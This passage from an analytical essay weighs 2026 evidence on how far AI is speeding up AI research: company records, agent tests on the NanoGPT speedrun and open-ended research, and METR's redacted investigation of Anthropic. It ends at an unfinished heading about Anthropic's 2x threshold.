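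People still came up with most of the ideas, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Researchers who worked on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the November report, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with the company's agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

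### Did autonomous performance stay flat?

*Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Ramez Naam, September 2026) uses OpenAI's own data to criticize large multipliers. OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 86% of real research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and finds July's results similar to the average for January to July.

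On METR's test tasks, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of three hours. Extrapolating from capability scores, Naam would have expected OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to have a horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long as the one in OpenAI's records. AI 2027 had forecast about 11 hours for July 2026. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain.

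The short horizon is a serious problem for forecasts that AI will soon run research alone. The evidence that performance was flat is weaker. Use of agents grew steeply during the year, so if the seven-month average counts every session equally, it mostly reflects recent sessions and would be close to July's figure even if success rates had risen. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved. OpenAI reports that success rates generally increased between January and July at several levels of difficulty, though this may include successes with human help.

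On the most open-ended tasks Anthropic's staff gave to Claude Code, company records for a similar period show that the success rate without corrections rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A Claude model judged the outcomes, and the mix of tasks could also have changed.

According to OpenAI's November report, the agents' unaided success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from researchers delegating different tasks.

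Naam has not changed his conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), he puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He argues that growth since June has been far slower than forecasts implied.

Both readings of OpenAI's data can be right, because they concern different success rates. METR calculates time horizons by fitting an S-shaped curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. Drawing such a curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives these rough values:

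| Success rate | Time horizon in March | Time horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Each curve has only two points, so the 80% values are a long extrapolation, though October's is the same as Naam's. This suggests that agents became much better at long tasks but still failed at a fair number of short ones, perhaps because the instructions were unclear or the tools broke.

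The multiplier depends on how much time agents save people. Suppose a researcher spends 20 minutes briefing an agent on a three-hour task and checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, the task takes about 2 hours 40 minutes on average, a speed-up of 1.1x. At 46%, it takes a little under two hours, a speed-up of 1.5x. An agent that fails more than half the time can therefore be worth using if its failures are quick to spot. An AI working alone on a project with dozens of steps would need to be far more reliable.

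The gap between benchmarks and real work is also smaller than it looks. METR's task times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI has skilled researchers in mind when it estimates how long its own tasks would take a person, that difference could explain much of the gap. Reviewers are also stricter than automated tests. If they reject half of the work that passes, as METR found, an 80% benchmark score corresponds to about 40% in practice. OpenAI's agents reached about 40% in October on tasks of roughly four hours.

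Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a different reply from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went in a few years from unreliable addition to what he describes as solving a Millennium Prize problem. His argument is a reason to doubt that short horizons will last, but it doesn't raise any estimate of how much AI was helping in 2026.

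### What output counts imply for the multiplier

The code record can be used to check the growth rate in Kokotajlo's forecast. In the Cobb-Douglas version of Kwa's model, coding uplift equals the rise in code output, so AI's contribution (uplift minus 1) rose from 4.8 in the first quarter of 2026 to 7 in the second. At that pace, it doubles in about five and a half months. If half of the code in both quarters was padding, the contribution rose from 1.9 to 3, which means it doubles in about four and a half months. Both doubling times are close to the five months Kokotajlo chose.

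The level of coding uplift is much less certain than its growth rate. The unadjusted record implies an uplift of 8x in the second quarter, four times Kokotajlo's 2x for August, but Rush's discounts reduce it to 2.5x. The growth rate is this stable only if the share of padding stayed constant. Growth was also much faster in the preceding quarter, with a doubling time of less than two months, so a forecaster could get very different dates by choosing a different pair of quarters.

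OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of their compute. With Greenblatt's exponents (0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute), losing 40% of the staff cuts progress to 76% of its former pace, and losing 30% of the compute cuts it to 85%. Agents worth exactly that much would make progress 1.3x or 1.2x as fast. These figures are only rough guides, because the question was hypothetical and a team that could choose whom to lose would give up its least productive members first.

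They are still far below what activity counts, such as an 11-fold rise in agent time, might suggest, and they fall within the 1.2x to 1.8x that Kwa's formula gives for Anthropic's code. The records from both companies fit a progress multiplier in that range for mid-to-late 2026. They can't rule out a higher one, because code counts don't measure any help AI gives with deciding what to try.

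## Tests of AI agents on research problems

The company records come from people and agents working together, so they can't show how much research an agent could do alone. To find out, researchers give an agent a problem, a budget and several days, then compare its results with what people have achieved. Agents do well when they can improve a score step by step, but much worse when they have to decide what counts as progress.

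### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must reach a fixed accuracy at predicting web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips, but they can change almost everything else about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up.

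In April, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which had made training 31x as fast, by the depth and origin of their ideas. Shallow and moderately difficult ideas, such as switching to a newly released software library, made training about 21x as fast, and deeper ideas multiplied that by only about 1.5. Techniques copied directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7x as fast, while ideas that contestants invented themselves made it 1.6x as fast. But developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, have adopted one of those inventions, Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights during training.

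Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person, and METR rated all four ideas shallow or moderate. One system, Station, found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug people had missed for months. Recent human records look similar, so METR doesn't conclude that AI has shallower ideas than people. METR also doesn't know how much the people guided these systems or how many attempts failed. In Parameter Golf, a similar contest, an agent called Aiden also set records, but almost all the ideas behind them came from human papers and participants, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer.

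### What agents achieved with $10,000

In July, METR (2026) tested agents on the contest under controlled conditions. It first estimated how long people take to make progress. Two prolific contestants recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that brought a total gain of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, then scaled the estimates up to match the contestants' own figures. This gave about 16 hours for each 1% since January 2025.

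The whole contest took about 1,650 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that comes to about $250,000, and a 1% gain costs about $2,500. These figures are very uncertain and probably too low. One contestant mentioned about 500 more hours of thinking and talking about ideas, which alone would add 30% to the total.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on record 78, from March 2026, which takes about 86 seconds. Each model worked alone for up to five days with 32 chips for its experiments. METR compared the models' gains with those the same spending on human work would produce. It uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which the gains are equal, and agents are better value than people only below this budget.

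The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR ran the code again. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon and a final gain of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and gained about 1%.

Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 means that it had gained about 1.3% by the time it had spent that much. The rest of its budget added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, although people would have gained nearly 3% with the same money. The contest's maintainer would have accepted ideas that account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models.

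METR concludes that agents working alone have had minimal effect on progress in the contest. They did contribute little to the total, but comparing a five-day run with two years of human work makes them look weaker than they were. Since January 2025 contestants had reduced the training time by an average of about 0.9% every five days, and Opus 4.8 reduced it by more than that in its five days. However, the contestants were volunteers, and by the end of the run Opus 4.8 was finding very little further improvement.

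The horizons also depend heavily on the price of human work. If people need $10,000 to achieve a 1% gain, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400. That is more than METR's budget for the run, so the agent would have been cheaper throughout the run. If people need only $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. Record 78 already included some AI-generated improvements, which left fewer easy ones for METR's agents to find. METR had tried starting from a 2024 record, but set those results aside because the models had memorized later improvements.

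According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric...*, METR also left out three models newer than those it tested: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for why an agent's gains run out. They compare an agent improving a program to a robot picking apples. The robot clears the low branches quickly but can't reach the high ones. People are slower but can reach the whole tree:

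```
apples left = λ × e^(−human rate × human effort − agent rate × agent effort)
            + (1 − λ) × e^(−human rate × human effort)
```

Here λ is the share of apples the agents can reach. The top line is for the low apples, which both people and agents pick, and the bottom line is for the high ones, which only people pick.

Suppose a training program takes 100 seconds to run. AI agents can cut at most 30 seconds from that, and each month of agent work cuts half of what is left of those 30 seconds. A month of human work costs the same and cuts the program's current running time by 10%.

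| Months of work | Training time with agents only | Training time with people only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 1 | 85 | 90 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 81 |
| 3 | 73.8 | 72.9 |
| 6 | 70.5 | 53.1 |
| 12 | 70.0 | 28.2 |

Agents are ahead for the first two months, but people overtake them in the third. After a year, the agents are stuck at 70 seconds, while people have reached 28 seconds.

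The best plan is to use agents for one month and then switch to people, because in the second month agents would save 7.5 seconds and people would save 8.5. The company then starts the second month at 85 seconds instead of 90. From there the time falls by 10% a month, as it would have without agents. The company stays about half a month ahead, so the agents have produced a one-off gain rather than a progress multiplier.

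Running the same agent again doesn't help much, since it has already found most of the improvements it can find. A better model can find harder ones and provide another one-off gain. If new models arrive often enough, these gains together look like a faster steady rate of progress. Cunningham and Shetty add that progress could sustain itself if each generation of agents improved the next by more than the last one did. Their model also leaves out the help that AI gives to human researchers. It therefore doesn't rule out a lasting acceleration, but it shows that the early gains of a single AI model are poor evidence for one.

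METR's results fit the model fairly well. As the formula assumes, the cost of a 1% gain from human work stayed roughly constant as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, and Opus 4.8's progress flattened out. Cunningham and Shetty put the contribution of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. At METR's wage, Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 equals 22 hours of work, or just over half a working week.

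### Anthropic's 52x

Agents have achieved much larger speedups on less optimized code. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3x as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52x as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4x as fast.

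Much of the contrast with the 1.5% gain on NanoGPT probably comes from the different starting points. Record 78 followed nearly two years of human work. Early in that contest, when people could still apply well-known techniques, a 1% gain cost only about $200. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original program leaves. Anthropic's test also differs in hardware, running on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, according to the AI company Prime Intellect. The rise from 3x to 52x is still good evidence that Claude improved, because every model had the same task.

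Making a test program faster is not the same as making research faster. For a company whose software efficiency doubles every six months, making all its training 52x as efficient would equal almost three years of progress, but Anthropic says the 52x result is not a real-world training speed-up. For the same company, a 1.5% gain on code it really uses would equal about four days of progress. Even that gain would only save computing time, and researchers would still have to choose their experiments and interpret the results.

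### Research without a score to improve

Anthropic came closer to testing whole research projects when it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety. The agents had to find out how well a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using a total of 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute.

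The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A numerical score lets agents try many approaches and keep whatever works, even if they don't understand why.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on research with no score to aim for. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and chips for its experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

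The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and only one fault in the software around them required a manual fix. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, then gave up the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting unusual data from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such method would work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

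An AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the same approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have fixed the papers. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

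Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. These biases could explain a borderline rejection, but probably not scores this low, since the reviewers complained about basic errors of method. The results are weaker evidence about newer models, or about routine research that doesn't have to meet a top conference's standard.

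### Measuring research taste

Dropping a good idea too early is a failure of research taste. In the AI Futures Model, research taste largely determines how fast progress is after coding is automated. There is little published evidence on how good AI's research taste is. The P-Zero Research results that led Lifland to expect faster improvement were unpublished when he used them, so other forecasters couldn't check how large the effect was or how the group measured it.

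Anthropic measured this more directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful detour. It then showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

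Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so this result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than they do. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview's rates were 64% for the weak choices and 20% for the strong ones, its suggestions would be better overall only if researchers chose badly more than about two-thirds of the time. The judge also had the outcome of the researcher's choice but could only estimate the outcome of Claude's. Still, a model that often suggests a better step when a project is going wrong could save a lot of time, provided researchers can tell when to follow its suggestions.

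Other researchers test research taste by having models predict which ideas will succeed. *TastyBench* checks whether models can predict which approaches will yield insights. It measures success by how quickly papers gather citations, which can depend on things other than the quality of their ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* compares models with human experts at choosing which of two ideas will perform better, using 1,585 pairs from conference papers. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas* reports a similar test with 11,488 pairs. Choosing between two experiments is an important part of research taste, but in these tests someone else has already come up with both options, and the ideas in published papers have usually been through some selection.

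### The parts of research that the tests leave out

These tests mostly cover writing code, running experiments and improving a known score on small models. Only the Kirgis study examines whether an agent can turn an open question into a convincing result, and people still chose the question. None of the tests shows whether agents could set a company's research agenda or decide whether a promising small-scale result justifies an expensive training run.

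Scale is a particular problem for the NanoGPT tests, because the contest's model has 124 million parameters and methods that work at that size may not help a frontier model. Kirgis and colleagues list an automated NanoGPT search by Prime Intellect in which the agents beat the company's human baseline, so METR's small gains may partly reflect its own set-up. Prime Intellect has also run 18 models on the speedrun for up to eight days each, but it has little confidence that methods found this way would be useful in real model training.

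For estimating the progress multiplier, the most serious omission from these tests is people working with AI. METR expects that a person who uses agents well could outperform either alone, but its test had no such teams. Weak results from agents working alone are so far compatible with the 1.2x to 1.8x that company records suggest. But they imply that most of the research speed-up with the models tested by METR and by Kirgis and colleagues depended on people choosing the problems and noticing when an approach had failed.

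How much this limits the multiplier depends on how much of AI research consists of improving a score. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The NanoGPT record partly supports this, since shallow and moderate ideas produced most of the speed-up. But contestants often took those ideas from people who had done the harder work elsewhere. If agents did all the work with a clear score and didn't help with the rest, labour uplift could reach 3.3x if that work took up 70% of researchers' time, but only 1.4x if it took up 30%. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development is work of this kind.

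## Measured acceleration in model capabilities

Researchers can also estimate the multiplier from how quickly models improve. If AI makes research much faster, a company's models should improve faster than they used to, and benchmark scores should show the change. But models can also start improving faster for reasons unrelated to AI's help, and the scores don't show the cause.

### From a trend to a multiplier

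Forecasters fit a trend line to a company's benchmark scores over time and check whether it steepens at some date. They divide the later slope by the earlier one to get the change in the overall rate of progress. They then have to estimate how much of the increase came from each possible cause, such as faster compute growth, hiring, better training methods and help from AI.

Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year on a capabilities index and now gain 24, which is 1.6x the old rate. If faster compute growth accounts for 3 of the 9 extra points and hiring for 2, AI can account for at most 4. AI alone would then have raised the rate from 15 points a year to at most 19, or about 1.3x.

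A one-off jump can look like a faster pace. Suppose a company's models keep gaining 15 points a year, but halfway through one year an unusually large model adds an extra 6 points at once. A straight line fitted to that year's scores would be about 1.5 times as steep as the old trend, even though the pace is the same before and after the jump.

### An acceleration with another cause

AI progress sped up in 2024, before AI was much help to researchers. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score across all companies began rising about 90% faster in April, and METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October.

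A 90% increase is the same 1.9x that METR later found at Anthropic. If software accounted for half of progress and compute growth was steady, software progress must have become 2.8x as fast. But researchers surveyed by AI 2027's forecasters the following winter estimated a progress multiplier of only 1.2x, so AI's help can explain only a small part of the 2024 acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links the acceleration in AI capabilities to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The study uses four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

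Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Flexible curves tend to fit past data well whether or not they are right, so Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

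On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The broad result held when Epoch AI selected the models in other ways. But on any single measure, several other accelerating curves did about as well, so the data can't determine the growth rate precisely.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their training on these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

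Attributing the acceleration to "reasoning models" is imprecise, because over the same few months companies also gave models more compute for answering each question and used more reinforcement learning. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, so progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

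### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Epoch AI used public scores, but METR had to look inside a company to find out whether AI was causing an acceleration. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

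Besides the benchmark scores and compute records, METR saw staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously, and forecasts for a future model. According to thezvi, METR also saw records that attribute progress to particular members of staff, which could help to check whether a few good hires explain an acceleration. Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews and in a few cases refused to provide information.

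METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9x as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. At that pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

Based on all its evidence, METR thinks that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which doesn't cover doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

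The result also depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different analysis choices give values from 1.1x, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9x.

METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, describes a marked acceleration as surprising because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe the rate was about 2x, but they still disagreed about the evidence.

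### What the unreleased models add

The case for a faster pace depends heavily on models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7x in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document that describes the model and its tests. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

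The scores of the released models could mean that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend, which rose 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead. When Anthropic later released Claude Opus 4.7, it calculated that the model was only about one point above the trend. thezvi considers the one-off jump a valid reading of the released models, but not once the unreleased ones are included.

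dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tested this by redrawing METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos Preview fits the data well, but only if the line after it is also steeper, at 1.63x the earlier slope. If the steeper line starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, the slope is 1.69x. The jump explains part of METR's 1.9x, but most of the acceleration remains.

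These fits use few data points. dprkay notes that two of the internal versions have the same dates as public models and differ from them by less than two points. They are probably versions of the same models, in which case they add little independent evidence. The possible jump is a good reason to take the lower half of METR's interval seriously, but it doesn't reduce the rate to 1x.

### Why METR ruled out compute growth

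METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute was already growing quickly during the earlier period, so its growth would have had to speed up to explain the acceleration.

As a rough estimate, if compute supplies half of progress and software kept its old pace, compute would have had to grow at 2.8 times its usual rate to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. Training compute usually grows about 4.5-fold a year, so at 2.8 times that rate it would grow about 67-fold (4.5^2.8). METR would almost certainly have noticed such a change in Anthropic's compute records.

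dprkay wonders whether METR's statement means only that compute did not grow faster over the period as a whole, in which case Mythos Preview's training run could still have used an unusually large amount. Software progress could also have sped up without any help from AI if Anthropic had greatly expanded the compute available for experiments, even with training runs growing at their usual pace.

### How METR arrived at "perhaps 80%"

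METR guesses that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration as of October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the estimate.

The public evidence gives it some support. METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, though it considers them hard to interpret. Staff said AI contributed more by helping people do research than by working fully autonomously. This fits the agent tests in the previous section, where agents working alone achieved little on open-ended problems.

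Hiring is the clearest rival explanation. METR's report quotes eleven researchers, and dprkay counts two who mention hiring, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. But staff numbers at leading companies had already been growing two- to threefold a year, so growth at that pace would continue the old trend. Hiring could explain an acceleration only if Anthropic had hired faster than before or hired much better people.

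Another researcher's preferred explanation appears in the public report only as a "redacted non-AI factor", so outsiders can't judge how much of the acceleration it might explain or whether METR gave it enough weight.

The timing also doesn't fit well with AI being the only cause. The faster pace begins in October 2025, when coding uplift was about 1.25x according to staff surveys. Under the first section's example assumptions, that would have raised the overall rate by only about 3%. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. For the pace to have stayed at 1.9x, AI's contribution would have had to grow about as fast as the other causes' contributions shrank.

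It seems more likely that the pace rose during the year. dprkay hypothesizes that Anthropic's progress ran at about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently. METR says it might be underestimating the acceleration, partly because there are signs of a further recent rise in some growth rates. A rising pace would make a large AI contribution in October more plausible, but most of the evidence would then come from the latest scores, which are the least certain.

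### Working back to the progress multiplier

Under AI 2027's averaging rule, and if compute growth has not changed, two formulas convert METR's results into an effect on software progress:

```
software rate = 1 + (overall rate − 1) / software's share of progress
AI's part     = 1 + 0.8 × (software rate − 1)
```

If half of progress comes from software, an overall rate of 1.9x requires software progress to run at 1 + 0.9 / 0.5 = 2.8 times its old pace. AI accounts for 80% of the extra 1.8, or 1.44, so AI alone would have raised software progress to about 2.4 times its old pace.

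The result changes with software's share and with the overall rate:

| Software's share of progress | Software rate at 1.9x overall | AI's part at 1.3x overall | AI's part at 1.9x overall | AI's part at 3x overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 3.4x | 1.6x | 2.9x | 5.2x |
| 50% | 2.8x | 1.5x | 2.4x | 4.2x |
| 60% | 2.5x | 1.4x | 2.2x | 3.7x |
| 67% | 2.4x | 1.4x | 2.1x | 3.4x |

Uncertainty about the overall acceleration affects the estimate most. With a software share of half, METR's range of 1.3x to 3x gives estimates from 1.5x to 4.2x. Using a software share of 38% instead of 67% raises the central estimate from 2.1x to 2.9x. The share of the acceleration due to AI matters less. With an overall acceleration of 1.9x and a software share of half, lowering AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to 50% reduces the estimate from 2.4x to 1.9x.

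The 2.4x compares software progress with its old pace, whereas a progress multiplier compares it with what Anthropic would achieve today without AI. If the other causes would have operated anyway, software progress without AI would now run at 1.36x its old pace. Dividing 2.8 by 1.36 gives a multiplier of about 2.1x. AI also contributed a little to the old pace. If it had already made software progress 10% faster then, the multiplier today would be about 2.2x.

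These figures are higher than the 1.2x to 1.8x from company records, but most of those records are from earlier in the year. Kwa's 2.8x figure for labour uplift was for the second quarter. If AI's contribution (the uplift above 1x) doubled in the five months to October, as Kokotajlo's forecast assumes for coding, labour uplift would have reached 4.6x, which gives a progress multiplier of about 2.3x. The same doubling from 1.6x, the lower figure based on Rush's discounts, gives a multiplier of only about 1.5x. METR's central estimate therefore fits the more generous reading of Anthropic's code records.

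It also bears on the dispute over compute bottlenecks. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour at most doubles research effort, so AI could have raised software progress to 1.5x by supplying labour alone, but not to 2.4x. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this because its understanding of them changed several times during the investigation.

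### What the result implies for researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, uses the same reasoning to estimate labour uplift. If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, software progress must be roughly 2.5x to 3x as fast. She widens this to 2x to 3x because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour uplift is the square of the software figure, or about 4x to 9x.

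Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps 10x, because AI's help has to keep increasing to maintain the faster pace. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. Her figure is close to the 12x that staff reported in Slack polls, though METR gave those answers little weight.

The adjustment for harder ideas could be much larger than Cotra's. For example, the invented company from the first section normally doubles its software efficiency every six months. If its software progress speeds up to 2.8x its normal rate, efficiency doubles 2.8 times in six months. If φ is 0.5, no work is duplicated and labour uplift is the only cause of the speedup, the required uplift is about 8x at the start and 27x six months later.

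No survey of researchers has produced an average that high. The difficulty of finding new ideas may rise more slowly than this example assumes, or the acceleration may be smaller than 2.8x or have lasted less than six months. AI could also be improving the choice of experiments, which would increase progress without requiring as much labour. The public evidence can't show which of these explanations is right, so Cotra's 10x is much less certain than the 1.9x she started from.

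### The baseline, the tasks and the other companies

A slow baseline period would make later acceleration look larger. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If its normal pace was 25% faster than the baseline suggests, the overall rate falls from 1.9x to about 1.5x, and AI's contribution falls from 2.4x to 1.8x.

The 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI found came at about the start of METR's baseline period, so the arrival of reasoning models doesn't by itself explain a second acceleration in October 2025. Reasoning models might explain part of the second acceleration if Anthropic was slower than its competitors to benefit from them.

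When METR included other developers' models, its estimate fell to 1.4x, which corresponds to an AI part of about 1.6x. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the drop. The scores may have understated Anthropic's earlier capabilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR doesn't choose between them, and each casts doubt on comparisons within the index.

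The index also favours tasks with clear answers, for which companies can train their models directly. Epoch AI's result on WeirdML shows that progress can accelerate on some tasks without accelerating on others. Naam thinks automatically scored benchmarks favour tidy problems and leave out the messiness of real work. OpenAI's records support part of this criticism, because agents there became much better at long tasks but still failed a fair number of short ones.

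METR replies that the bias could run in either direction. It saw evidence that growth in AECI has at times understated growth in the models' real-world effects. But METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks and is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader ones. The 2.4x estimate therefore applies most safely to research that improves performance on checkable tasks.

It also applies to only one company. Anthropic may use AI more heavily than its competitors do, and no outside group has published a comparable investigation of another leading developer. METR has since tested models that anyone can use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results and concludes that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Such tests can show whether public models are improving quickly, but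 not how much of the improvement came from AI's help inside a company.

### Evidence that outsiders can't check

METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Their agreement allowed METR to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. Anthropic said it was trying to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

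METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Readers can refit the published AECI scores, as dprkay did, and judge the size of the acceleration for themselves, but they can't do the same for its causes.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how the findings looked, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A doubling of progress could attract investors or alarm regulators, so it's hard to say which result would have served that interest. METR's conclusion is somewhat more credible because METR had earlier doubts and was willing to list non-AI causes, but these are no substitute for evidence that others can examine.

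Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what causes the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it and increase the risks that concern METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

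The argument is reasonable for details of training methods but weaker for summary figures, such as the growth rates of staff and experiment compute before and after October 2025. Those figures would help outsiders assess the 80% without revealing how any method works. thezvi would go further and have the US Congress subpoena the full report.

### Anthropic's threshold of 2x

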